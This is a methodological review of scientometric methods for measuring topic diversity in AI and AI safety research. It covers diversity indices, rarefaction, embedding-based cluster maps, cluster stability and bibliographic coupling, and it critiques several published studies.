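A small sample of papers tends to miss rare topics, so a larger corpus usually looks more diverse than a smaller one, even if the authors in both have the same interests. Only two of the 2,328 papers in the conference count are on AI welfare, and a random sample of 100 would miss both about 92% of the time.

On average, such a sample would include only about 12 of the 17 areas. Its effective number would be about 7.4 by entropy, down from 8.0 for the full set, and a little under 6 by squared shares, down from 6.1. A small sample lowers the number of topics most, because one paper is enough to add a topic, and the squared-shares figure least, because rare topics hardly affect it.

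Even squared shares are unreliable in very small samples. The three conferences accepted 26 safety papers in 2020 and 999 in the incomplete year 2026. Even if the mix of topics had stayed the same, 26 papers would give an average effective number of topics of only a little over 5. An index calculated separately for each year would therefore tend to show AI safety becoming more diverse simply because the number of papers grew.

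The usual correction for unequal corpus sizes is rarefaction. A researcher draws random samples of equal size from each corpus, calculates the index for each sample, and averages the results over many draws. To compare 26 papers with 999, the researcher would repeatedly draw 26 from the larger set. This makes the comparison fair, but with 26 papers it would detect only a large difference.

Rarefaction measures how varied a typical set of 26 papers is, rather than how many ideas the whole field is exploring. A field that grows a hundredfold may explore far more ideas in total while samples of a fixed size become less diverse. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may underestimate the range of ideas in a growing research community for a similar reason.

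### AI research on arXiv up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues offer the most complete model of how to run a diversity study, although they studied AI research in general, not AI safety. From the 1.84 million papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020, they took the roughly 89,000 in four categories closely tied to AI. They then added papers from other categories whose abstracts contained unusually many AI terms.

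The researchers then used a topic model called topSBM to find topics, which are groups of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. topSBM sets the number of topics automatically and treats each abstract as a mixture of them. Of the 750 topics it found, the researchers removed 193 that appeared in more than a tenth of the papers, most of them collections of generic academic words. They also removed topics of one or two words that were hard to interpret.

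They measured diversity in three ways, with three settings each:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Herfindahl-Hirschman index of all topics present | The same index, with each paper under its main topic | Shannon entropy |
| Weitzman | Cosine distance | Chebyshev distance | Jaccard distance |
| Rao-Stirling | Cosine distance | Correlation distance | Cosine distance, with each paper under its main topic |

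The distances are different ways of measuring how rarely two topics occur in the same papers. Using nine versions makes it harder for one arbitrary choice to determine the result.

The balance and Rao-Stirling measures show that diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stayed flat from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. One version of it rose again in recent years, then dropped in 2020. The researchers suggest the drop may reflect incomplete data for that year, because fewer papers mean fewer topics and so fewer distances to add up.

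It is not surprising that the Weitzman measure gives a different result, because it depends on the range of topics that exist, not on how many people work on them. If AI research kept all its old topics while most new papers went to deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), balance would fall without reducing Weitzman diversity.

The graphs do not show how large the changes were. To fit nine versions on the same scale, Klinger and colleagues converted each into standard deviations from its own average. On that scale, a rise from 100 to 102 effective topics can look the same as a rise from 100 to 200.

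They ran three further tests, repeating each 20 times with between 200 and 400 topics:

- They redefined the AI corpus using papers that cited, or were cited by, a sample of 10,000 of the original papers.
- They replaced topSBM with an older topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, on a sample of 50,000 papers.
- They drew 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, so that recent years could not dominate the topics.

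The results were broadly the same. Diversity rose in the mid-2010s, then stagnated and, in some versions, declined. Some Weitzman versions again showed a different trend. The test with equal numbers of papers is the most valuable of the three, because 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012. Without it, corpus size could have explained the early rise.

The study is about whether AI research is narrowing, and its evidence that diversity stagnated is stronger than its evidence that diversity declined. Zhou and colleagues applied the Gini coefficient to 494,311 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals between 1990 and 2021, sorted into 150 topics, and found that inequality began to rise around 2012. They describe this rise as consistent with the earlier finding of a narrowing, but the earlier study shows diversity growing between 2012 and 2017, when Zhou and colleagues found papers becoming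 less evenly spread across topics.

The two studies may conflict because they use different corpora. Papers on arXiv come from people who choose to post there, and research on computer vision and language became much more prominent in the arXiv data over the period. If researchers in those fields were adopting arXiv as well as growing in number, the archive could have become more diverse while the conferences and journals became less so. Sampling 1,000 papers a year would not correct for that. The studies also use different topic models, and the Gini coefficient leaves out variety. It is hard to say which difference matters most without running both indices on both corpora.

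Even a clear decline in diversity could mean that researchers are consolidating around better methods. Deep learning was far better than older methods at many tasks, which is a good reason to move to it. Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may be unhelpful, for example if academics stick to old methods out of inertia or because they lack the skills or equipment for new ones. They worry more that a method's early success can attract money, data and hardware, making alternatives hard to pursue.

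### Companies and universities

To see whether companies narrow the field, Klinger and colleagues divided papers published after 2015 into those with at least one company author and those with none. They drew 1,000 papers from each group, measured the diversity of each sample, and repeated this 30 times for each version of each measure. Company research was less diverse on all nine versions of the measures, including all three versions of the Weitzman measure. Companies specialised in subjects such as language, computer vision, advertising and computing hardware, and did relatively little research on health or on the social and ethical implications of AI.

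The same study also compares individual organisations, but the evidence there is much weaker. For 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, the researchers used a regression to test whether being a company predicted lower diversity between 2018 and 2020, controlling for the year and the number of papers. They ran it for all nine versions, with and without a separate term for each organisation, which gives 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations.

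Fifteen of the 18 estimates are negative, meaning that companies are less diverse. But chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when an estimate is about twice its standard error. That ratio, the t-value, exceeds 1.96 in size for only five estimates and is below 1 for nine. The published table nevertheless marks all 18 as statistically significant at the 10% level or better, including one with a t-value of −0.15, so its significance marks are unreliable.

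Nine of the estimates have a further problem because their models include a separate term for each organisation. No organisation's company status changes over the three years, so these terms already account for everything that company status could explain. The company estimate therefore depends on how the software divides the effect between company status and the organisation terms. Of the nine estimates without those terms, only two have t-values above 1.96 in absolute value, one for Weitzman diversity and one for Rao-Stirling.

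The strong result for pooled papers and the weak one for organisations may both be right. Suppose ten companies each work on the same 20 topics, and ten universities each work on 20 topics that no other university covers. Every organisation is equally diverse, but the companies cover 20 topics in total and the universities cover 200. Overlap between companies could therefore make their combined research narrow even if the typical company is as broad as the typical university. Such overlap is closer to what people mean by crowding than a narrow focus at any one company is.

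The number of papers in a corpus also has a positive and highly significant effect in all 18 regressions. For Weitzman diversity, the model without separate organisation terms explains between 91% and 97% of the variation, almost all of it through the number of papers. An organisation's Weitzman score is therefore nearly a measure of how much it publishes.

Estimates for individual organisations put several universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, among the narrowest, alongside Google and Microsoft, although Klinger and colleagues warn that most of these estimates are very uncertain. These elite universities collaborate heavily with companies. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations on average (26.5 compared with 13.6), and choice of topic explained only part of the difference. Companies may therefore influence what others study, but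 the researchers did not test whether anyone changed topic as a result.

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, repeated the comparison on about 9,250 AI papers with published code in four fields, namely computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. He took three topic labels for each paper from OpenAlex, calculated the Shannon entropy for academic and industry papers, and used rarefaction with 1,000 draws to equalise the size of the groups. Academic papers were more diverse than industry papers in all four fields. Papers with an industry author also combined topics in more conventional ways.

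About 80% of the papers had only academic authors, 15% had both academic and industry authors, and 5% had only industry authors. The mixed teams chose topics similar to those of the industry teams. Houssard interprets this as a sign that one industry author is enough to pull a project towards industry's interests. Alternatively, academics who already share those interests may be more likely to find industry partners. The study compares different papers, so it can't show whether the same academics chose different topics before they collaborated.

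Programming languages followed a different pattern from topics. Academic projects relied more heavily on a few languages, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.77, compared with 0.64 for purely industrial projects. A group can therefore cover few subjects while using a wide range of tools. Something similar could be true in AI safety, where counting research areas would not show whether everyone in an area uses the same method.

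### Newer evidence on AI and computer science

Klinger and colleagues' data end before the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and the rapid growth in AI safety research that followed. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period, using 13,388 papers that users of the AI platform Hugging Face selected as noteworthy between May 2023 and April 2026. A language model gave each paper about three topic labels in its own words. The labels' monthly entropy stayed around 7.9 bits, and the paper concludes from this that AI research is broadening rather than converging.

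That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. An entropy of 7.9 bits corresponds to about 240 effective labels, but the monthly figures ranged from 6.9 to 8.6 bits, or from about 120 to 390 labels, so a line that looks almost flat in bits covers a threefold range. The number of papers also grew from 259 in the first month to a peak of 923 in October 2025. Months with more papers should score higher, so a flat line may conceal some narrowing, and Du and colleagues do not describe correcting for this.

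The model sometimes gave the same subject different labels, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as two topics. When Du and colleagues merged such variants, the five largest topics covered 56% of the papers. This total probably counts some papers twice, since a paper can have several labels, but the papers still look much more concentrated than the figure of 240 effective labels suggests. Merging two of the 17 safety areas has the same effect on a smaller scale.

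*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use topic labels. It compares pairs of papers among 2.5 million full texts in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. For each pair, it measures the Jensen-Shannon distance between the papers' words, and separately between their scientific terms. This distance is 0 when two papers use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they have no words in common. The average distance works like Rao-Stirling diversity with every paper as its own topic. It has an advantage over entropy because adding more papers of the same kind does not raise it.

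The average distance between computer science papers fell almost linearly over the decade, while the distance between papers in physics and mathematics barely changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. AI writing tools cannot be the main cause, because the decline began well before ChatGPT and seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. This is the best recent evidence of convergence, but it covers all of computer science, and AI safety is a tiny part of that.

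Part of the decline may also come from how people write. Health and life sciences at first appeared to be converging too, especially after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of this to standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions. After they removed 105 such phrases, the trends were much closer to flat.

The researchers do not report a similar correction for computer science, although its papers were also becoming more standardised. The proportion following a common order of five sections rose from 25% to 55% over the decade. The researchers' check of the most common technical terms in these papers supports their explanation that the topics themselves are converging, but papers on different questions can still share a format and much of their vocabulary.

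## Maps made from the text of papers

The effective number of topics depends heavily on where the boundaries between areas are drawn. Researchers can use an algorithm to cluster the papers' embeddings instead of drawing the boundaries by hand. This removes some arbitrary choices but adds others, and each step of the clustering can make a field look more or less concentrated than it is.

### From abstract to map

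Making a map starts with a short text for each paper, usually its title and abstract. Abstracts are easy to collect and give a paper's main claims, but they leave out most of its method. Papers based on different experiments can have similar abstracts, and papers based on almost the same experiment can describe it in different terms.

The next step is to embed each text, often in 768 dimensions. Which papers end up close together depends on the embedding model's training. SPECTER, a model for scientific papers from the Allen Institute for AI, learned partly from citations, so it tends to place papers close together if they are likely to cite each other. It may therefore separate communities that work on the same problem without citing each other, which is also a weakness of grouping papers by citations.

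Researchers often compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity, which is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the embeddings' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The maximum is 1, when the embeddings point in the same direction. The main alternative is Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

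People can't visualize 768 dimensions, so the next step is often to reduce them to two and draw a plot. This always loses information. For example, four papers can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, at the corners of a triangular pyramid, but not on a flat page. If you place them at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so two pairs of papers look less alike than the others when they are not. In 768 dimensions, up to 769 papers can be equally far apart.

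Embeddings of real papers vary along many of those dimensions. Hao and colleagues embedded papers from the natural sciences and needed 86 dimensions to keep 80% of the variation between the papers, and 135 to keep 90%.

The two most popular methods for drawing such plots, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each paper next to its nearest neighbours and give much less weight to long distances. Two papers that almost touch on the plot are probably similar, but the width of a gap between groups and the area a group covers are much less informative. Two clusters at opposite edges of the page may be no more different than two in the middle, so such a plot is not a reliable way to judge how isolated a research area is.

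t-SNE plots can also change from one run to the next, so Hao and colleagues drew some of their plots using only the first two of each embedding's 768 numbers. These plots are exactly reproducible, but they leave out the other 766 numbers, and there is no reason to expect the first two to be especially informative. The paper's measurements used the full embeddings, so they don't depend on either kind of plot.

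The next step is to cluster the papers, and the best-known method is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, usually at random. It assigns every paper to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats these two steps until no paper changes cluster. Adding clusters always brings papers closer to their centres, so researchers often use the elbow method, which means choosing the point after which another cluster reduces these distances only slightly. Locating that point is often a matter of judgement.

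K-means puts every paper in a cluster, including papers that resemble nothing else. Density-based methods group papers that are packed closely together and leave out isolated ones. BERTopic, a popular tool, usually shortens the embeddings with UMAP and then clusters them this way, so UMAP's distortions can affect the clusters as well as the picture. Leaving papers out also complicates any measure of concentration. If 30 of 100 papers have no cluster, a cluster of 21 papers holds 21% of all the papers but 30% of the clustered ones.

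Finally, someone has to name the clusters. BERTopic suggests words that are common in one cluster and rare in the others. A clear name can make a group of loosely related papers look like an established research area.

### The first map of alignment research

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, made the first such map of work on alignment. Their two largest sources were the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They embedded titles and abstracts with SPECTER, and k-means with the elbow method gave them five clusters. They named these after skimming some of the articles and looking at who had written the most in each:

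- **Agent alignment** deals with systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error.
- **Alignment foundations** tries to clarify the basic concepts of the field.
- **Tool alignment** deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- **AI governance** covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
- **Value alignment** tries to learn what people want and stop systems from acting against it.

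Kirchner and colleagues said that they had clustered the papers in all 768 dimensions and used UMAP only to draw the published two-dimensional plot. They were replying to a reader who had assumed that the clustering was also two-dimensional. The clusters overlap slightly in the plot, which supports their account, because k-means in two dimensions would have separated the clusters with straight borders.

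Five clusters are too few to show much about concentration. Interpretability, the largest area in both conference counts, has no cluster of its own. That could be because the map dates from 2022, before most of the field's growth, or because five clusters are too coarse to separate it.

The map's foundations cluster contained most of the field's early influential work, but it was largely disconnected from research on agents and tools, and a relatively small group wrote much of it. Kirchner and colleagues concluded that this research was insular and poorly integrated with applied work.

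The cluster may be less separate than it looks, for two reasons. Most of its work appeared on the Alignment Forum, and the researchers acknowledge that formatting differences between forum posts and arXiv papers bias the embeddings, so some of the distance may reflect writing style. Also, when they added more arXiv papers, these seemed to fill some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment, which suggests that part of the gap was due to papers missing from the corpus.

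They had added those papers because the number of arXiv papers on alignment appeared to fall after 2020, which was suspicious because activity on the Alignment Forum was growing quickly at the time. The number appeared to fall because many of the reading lists they had collected papers from dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them.

To find the missing papers, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment articles in their collection from the other articles those cited. They applied it to arXiv's main AI category and added every paper that scored above 75%, which turned the fall into a rapid rise. The correction may still miss some newer topics, because a classifier trained on older papers is best at finding papers that resemble them.

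Kirchner and colleagues then redrew the plot with the added papers and found that the five original clusters still occupied distinct regions. This is a fairly weak test because they did not rerun k-means. They told a reader who asked that the clusters might look slightly different if they had.

### Terms shared by safety and ethics

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, mapped words instead of papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383. They then used the program VOSviewer to link terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. The terms fell into four clusters: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe learning by trial and error, the accuracy and robustness of classifiers, and adversarial attacks.

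This map has little in common with the one from 2022, probably mainly because the corpora differ. The search required words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brought in a lot of work on noisy data and unusual inputs, and it left out the forums where most of the work on alignment foundations appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take their clusters as a strong reason to see AI safety as an extension of traditional safety engineering. The clusters show that such research exists, but a search for "robust" was likely to find it.

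A term map also can't show how many papers each topic has, because one abstract can contribute words to several clusters. The largest cluster, on human and social concerns, may partly reflect how authors introduce their work, since a paper about classifiers might mention trust only in its first sentence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, of which 383 came from their earlier study and 1,397 from a list of research organisations and individual researchers. They made term maps with VOSviewer and topic maps with BERTopic, but found the maps too coarse to compare particular risks and used them only to help draft categories.

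The study's main findings therefore come from reading titles and abstracts. The two researchers listed 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks, and one of them assigned up to three risks to each paper, working in random order to reduce bias. Because only one person labelled the papers, there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have agreed.

The ethics papers look heavily concentrated. Bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, more than twice as often as any other ethics risk. Workplace surveillance, environmental harm and people's ability to challenge automated decisions were almost entirely ethics topics, while self-improving systems, collusion between systems and outsiders tampering with a system's reward signals were almost entirely safety topics.

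To find overlaps, the annotator also labelled every paper from the combined list, so that an ethics paper could receive a safety risk and vice versa. This produced seven shared problems. For five of them, the two fields asked noticeably different questions:

| Shared problem | Focus of ethics papers | Focus of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that people can understand and act on | How a model works inside, and how to monitor and control it |
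| Unreliable benchmarks | Fairness | Performance, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Unclear data sources | Accountability, copyright and abusive content | Effects on what a model can do and memorise |
| Data that change after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |

The other two were misunderstandings of what a system can or should do, and malicious use.

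Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope that finding overlaps will help the fields avoid duplicating work, and warn that separate communities can "rediscover" each other's ideas. As the table shows, a shared label is only a starting point for finding such cases. An ethics paper on whether a rejected loan applicant can use an explanation and a safety paper on a model's internal circuits both concern interpretability, but the first does not make the second redundant.

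They also used embeddings to test whether the fields were converging. For each year, they averaged the cosine similarity across every pair of one ethics paper and one safety paper. The average rose over time, apparently because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers, with less movement the other way.

That may be real convergence, but the researchers suggest that AI writing tools could be making papers sound more alike. A change in the corpus could also be the cause. The search behind the original 383 safety papers ended in November 2023, so all later safety papers come from the list of organisations and researchers. If papers from that list are more often about language models and society than the older engineering papers are, average similarity would rise even if no researcher had changed topics.

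### How much the clusters move

Arb Research rejected automated clustering, reporting on its *Methodology* page that the result "wasn't very good", but it doesn't explain the method. The only attempt it describes was having an AI system revise the list of research agendas to fit the collected papers, and it lists specialised embeddings among the options the team was still considering. It is therefore unclear whether the result counts against text maps, since the failure may reflect the difficulty of having AI write a taxonomy rather than a weakness of embeddings.

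Embeddings might not capture Arb Research's agendas well. The team groups work by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological" about the people involved, and the last of these may not show up in an abstract. A paper can also belong to several agendas in the review, but k-means assigns it to only one cluster.

A basic test of any set of clusters is to change one setting, rerun the clustering, and count how many papers change cluster. Even the random starting point can affect the result. For example, if four papers sit at the corners of a square, splitting them into left and right pairs is exactly as good as splitting them into top and bottom pairs, so the split k-means produces depends on where the cluster centres start.

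Two runs can number the same clusters differently, so cluster 3 in one may be cluster 8 in the other. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by comparing how the runs group pairs of papers. The formula is (R − E) / (1 − E), where R is the share of pairs that both runs put together or both keep apart, and E is the share expected by chance. A score of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction for chance matters because two random groupings of papers into 56 equal clusters would agree on about 96% of pairs, nearly all of them pairs that both groupings kept apart.

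Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, ran an unusually thorough version of this test while studying how research teams should organise work done with AI. They used k-means to group 2,258 short statements about how software teams work into 56 clusters, which a language model sorted into broader families. They then repeated the clustering with different settings, matched each new cluster to the family it overlapped most, and counted how many statements stayed in their original family.

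| Change | Statements that stayed in their family |
|---|---|
| Different random start (three runs) | 71–72% |
| 45 clusters instead of 56 | 70.5% |
| 75 clusters instead of 56 | 72.7% |
| Different embedding model | 65.7% |
| Ward linkage instead of k-means | 68.7% |
| Average linkage instead of k-means | 55.2% |

Ward and average linkage both build clusters by repeatedly merging smaller ones, but they use different rules to choose which to merge.

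These percentages overstate how stable the families were. One family held 43% of the statements, so random clusters would have scored about 43%. Agreement was therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect when the random start changed, and about 40% of the way when the embedding model changed. The 56 smaller clusters were less stable than the families. With the same texts, embedding model and number of clusters, runs from different random starts had adjusted Rand indices of only 0.27 to 0.31.

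AI safety papers might give more stable results, because an abstract contains more information than a one-sentence statement, and Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite deliberately removed technical vocabulary that could have helped separate the statements. Their results are still a good reason not to trust the size of a small cluster from a single run. If a map shows that a niche topic's share of papers has doubled, the same change should appear with other random starts and at least one other embedding model.

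Repeating the process can also improve the groups. The language model in this study sorted the 56 clusters into families five times, given a random 80% of them each time. Pairs of sorts agreed only moderately, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.58, so the researchers based the final families on how often clusters were grouped together. The same approach could identify a core of AI safety papers that are almost always grouped together, and papers on the borders between topics.

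Clusters can be stable across runs without grouping documents by subject. For example, an embedding model may separate forum posts from arXiv papers in every run because their formatting differs. Someone has to read documents from each cluster to check whether they share a subject or just a style.

### Knowledge extent

Another approach is to measure how widely papers are spread without dividing them into clusters. Hao and colleagues (Nature, 2026) used such a measure, which they call knowledge extent, to compare natural science papers that use AI with papers that don't.

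The calculation starts with the embeddings of n papers, p₁ to pₙ. Their average position, or centroid, is c = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n. Knowledge extent is the distance from the centroid to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Hao and colleagues describe this as the "diameter" of the space the papers cover, although it is closer to a radius.

Like most diversity indices, knowledge extent tends to be higher for larger sets of papers, so the researchers compared samples of equal size. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each discipline, calculated the knowledge extent of each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% lower for AI papers. It was lower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

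Surprisingly, knowledge extent can rise when a field becomes more concentrated, as the invented field of 100 papers and ten topics shows. Assume that all the papers on a topic have the same embedding and that every topic is at distance 1 from every other. If each topic has ten papers, the knowledge extent is 0.67. If one topic has 73 papers and the others have three each, the field is much more concentrated, but the knowledge extent rises to 0.86 because the centroid moves towards the large topic and away from the small ones. The average paper's distance from the centroid falls from 0.67 to 0.38, which better reflects the change.

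Knowledge extent therefore measures how far the most unusual paper is from the centre, and is of little use for measuring how many papers share the same topic. Hao and colleagues' second result is more relevant to concentration. They found that AI papers also had lower entropy, meaning the papers were spread less evenly across problems. However, they explain only knowledge extent in detail in their methods section, so it is hard to tell how the entropy result depends on the way they divided papers into problems.

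The 4.63% figure is a reduction in knowledge extent, which is a distance, although the study's abstract describes it as a reduction in the "collective volume of scientific topics". Shrinking the radius of a 768-dimensional ball by 4.63% would remove more than 99.99% of its volume. The figure also does not mean that scientists who use AI study 4.63% fewer topics.

The highly significant test results don't make the difference more important either. The tests treat each of the 1,000 draws as an observation, and the researchers could have taken any number of draws. With enough draws, even a tiny difference between the two sets of papers would become statistically significant.

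The result did hold up in several other checks. AI papers still had a smaller knowledge extent when the researchers used cosine distance, reduced the embeddings to 135 dimensions, or kept only papers that were also in Web of Science, a more selective database. They got similar results using only papers from 2023 onwards.

These checks all used embeddings from the same model, SPECTER 2.0. Papers that use AI share a method, whereas the comparison papers use many different ones, and a shared method could affect the embeddings. A study of tumours and a study of earthquakes may both mention neural networks and cite the same papers about them, which could bring their embeddings closer together even though their subjects are unrelated. Measuring the knowledge extent of papers that share some other method would help to show whether AI is special. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology,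 but on patterns of citation rather than knowledge extent.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) supports part of the previous study's conclusion. It applied a language model to the abstracts of 227 million works in all fields to identify those that used AI as a research method. These works were concentrated in fewer topics than the rest. But both studies rely on OpenAlex, so they share any gaps or errors in its records.

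*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, found that papers using AI scored higher for novelty and creativity, even with computer science excluded. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) accepts Hao and colleagues' evidence of narrowing, but notes that AI has drawn attention to less-explored areas in some settings. These findings can all be true, because a hundred papers might each bring a neural network to a subject where it is new and still make science as a whole more uniform. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Claims about AI and science* (2026), sensibly advises treating the study's numbers as specific to their context.

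Hao and colleagues also looked for reasons why researchers use AI more on some topics than others, which could help tell consolidation from herding. AI use was almost uncorrelated with a topic's earlier citations or funding, but it did correlate with how often papers on the topic used words such as "data" and "dataset". That correlation rose from 0.24 in the earliest period to 0.43 in the most recent. This suggests that researchers use AI where there is enough data for it to work, and are not simply imitating each other. But papers that use AI are likely to mention data more often, so they may account for part of the correlation.

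The study excludes computer science and mathematics, so only its method can be applied to AI safety, and it would need changes to work on such a small field. The conference count includes 999 safety papers in 2026, its largest year, so no single year has enough for a sample of 1,000. Samples of 100 would be possible from 2023 onwards, but 2023 had only 101 papers, so every sample from that year would be almost the same.

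A small corpus also gives a single odd paper more influence. Hao and colleagues had about 311,000 AI papers, so each would appear in few samples. The most unusual of the 2023 safety papers would appear in about 99% of samples and largely determine the result. If the corpus included forum posts, that paper might stand out only because of its format. The average distance between papers would be a safer choice for AI safety, because no single paper can change it much.

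## Citation and co-authorship networks

Text maps compare how authors describe their work, while network studies use records of what authors cite and whom they write with. A network consists of nodes, here papers or people, and the links between them.

### Shared references and later citations

The simplest link between two papers is a direct citation. But two papers on the same problem often do not cite each other, especially if they appeared in the same month, so researchers also use two indirect links. Bibliographic coupling measures the similarity of two papers by the references they share, and co-citation measures it by how often later papers cite both. *Science mapping*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, traces coupling to 1963 and co-citation to 1973.

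A raw count of shared references favours papers with long reference lists. To correct for this, Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, divide the count by a figure that grows with the length of both lists:

ω = |Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ| / √(|Rᵢ| × |Rⱼ|)

The top of the fraction is the number of works on both lists, and |Rᵢ| and |Rⱼ| are the lengths of the lists. The result is 0 if the papers share no references and 1 if their lists are identical. Take two invented papers:

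| Paper | Works on its reference list |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

They share works 2, 3 and 4, so their coupling is 3 / √(4 × 9) = 0.5.

A review article with 400 references, including all four of paper A's, would share more references with A than B does, but its coupling with A would be only 4 / √(4 × 400) = 0.1. *On bibliographic networks* (2013) proposes a different correction, which averages the shared proportion of each list. By that formula, A and B score 0.54 (the average of 3/4 and 3/9), while A and the review score 0.505 (the average of 4/4 and 4/400). The review looks almost unrelated to A under the first formula, but nearly as close to A as B is under the second. According to ISKO, bibliometricians still disagree about which correction is best.

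Coupling works on new papers because a paper has its full reference list on the day it appears. Co-citation gives a reliable score only after many later papers have cited both works, which usually takes years, and most AI safety research is too recent for that. Co-citation also leaves out papers that nobody cites, whereas coupling gives them the same weight as famous ones. One advantage of co-citation is that its scores can change as researchers discover connections that the original authors missed.

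Coupling also grouped papers more accurately than co-citation or direct citation within the corpus when Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019) compared them. *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* used several kinds of citation link to group papers from cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics, then checked how similar the texts within each group were. Direct citation that also used papers outside the corpus did about as well as coupling, or slightly better. The test used text similarity because a citation measure would favour groups made from the same citations. It assumes that text similarity is a good guide to whether papers belong together, and it did not include computer science.

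Two papers can share references without studying the same question, though. Grauwin and colleagues used bibliographic coupling to map about 215,000 articles related to complex systems, and looked for the references that most connected different subfields. The top reference was *Numerical Recipes*, a series of books of computing routines, and most of the others were also handbooks or tools for analysing data. In AI safety, many papers cite the same language models, benchmarks and training methods, so some of their coupling will reflect common tools and methods rather than common questions.

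Conversely, the same study found that researchers in several subfields described their subject as "self-organization", but no work was among the ten most used references in all of those subfields. A popular label can therefore make separate lines of research look like one crowded topic.

### From links to clusters

Once every pair of papers has a similarity score, an algorithm looks for groups of papers with strong links to one another. Waltman and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the highest total score:

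Q = Σ (rᵢⱼ − γ), over all pairs of papers in the same cluster

Here rᵢⱼ is the similarity of papers i and j, and γ is a threshold that the researcher sets. If two papers are in the same cluster, the pair adds to the total when its similarity is above γ and subtracts when it is below.

Suppose papers A and B have a similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with paper C. If the threshold γ is 0.2, grouping A and B scores 0.3, and adding C lowers the total to 0.1, so C stays out. If γ is 0.05, A and B score 0.45 and all three score 0.55, so C joins them. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of γ and shouldn't be read as the number of topics in the field.

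Another common score, modularity, has a built-in null model. It compares the number of links inside clusters with the number expected in a randomised network, where each paper keeps its number of links but the links connect papers at random. A paper that shares references with thousands of others will share some with almost any group, so this comparison keeps such links from counting too much.

As with k-means, two runs of these algorithms can produce different clusters. To reduce this problem, ETO, which also runs a public map of scientific research, clusters its papers five times and drops any citation link whose two papers landed in the same cluster fewer than three times. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset behind the map, fewer than 1% of articles now change cluster from one run to the next. ETO's clusters are far more stable than the text clusters in *TRACE*, but partly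 because ETO removes the links and papers that cause instability.

### CSET's eight clusters

In February 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya published CSET's study of AI safety, which used an early version of this map. They looked for research in three areas: robustness (avoiding failures in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of following a fixed goal.

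They began with a list of keywords and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the keywords and at least half the papers were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers were relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

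| Area | Main subject | Papers | Estimated share relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data and hidden triggers | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making neural networks easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
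| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% |

Each relevance estimate has a margin of about 10 percentage points. In an appendix, the study gives lower figures for the last two clusters, 56% and 59%, without explaining the difference.

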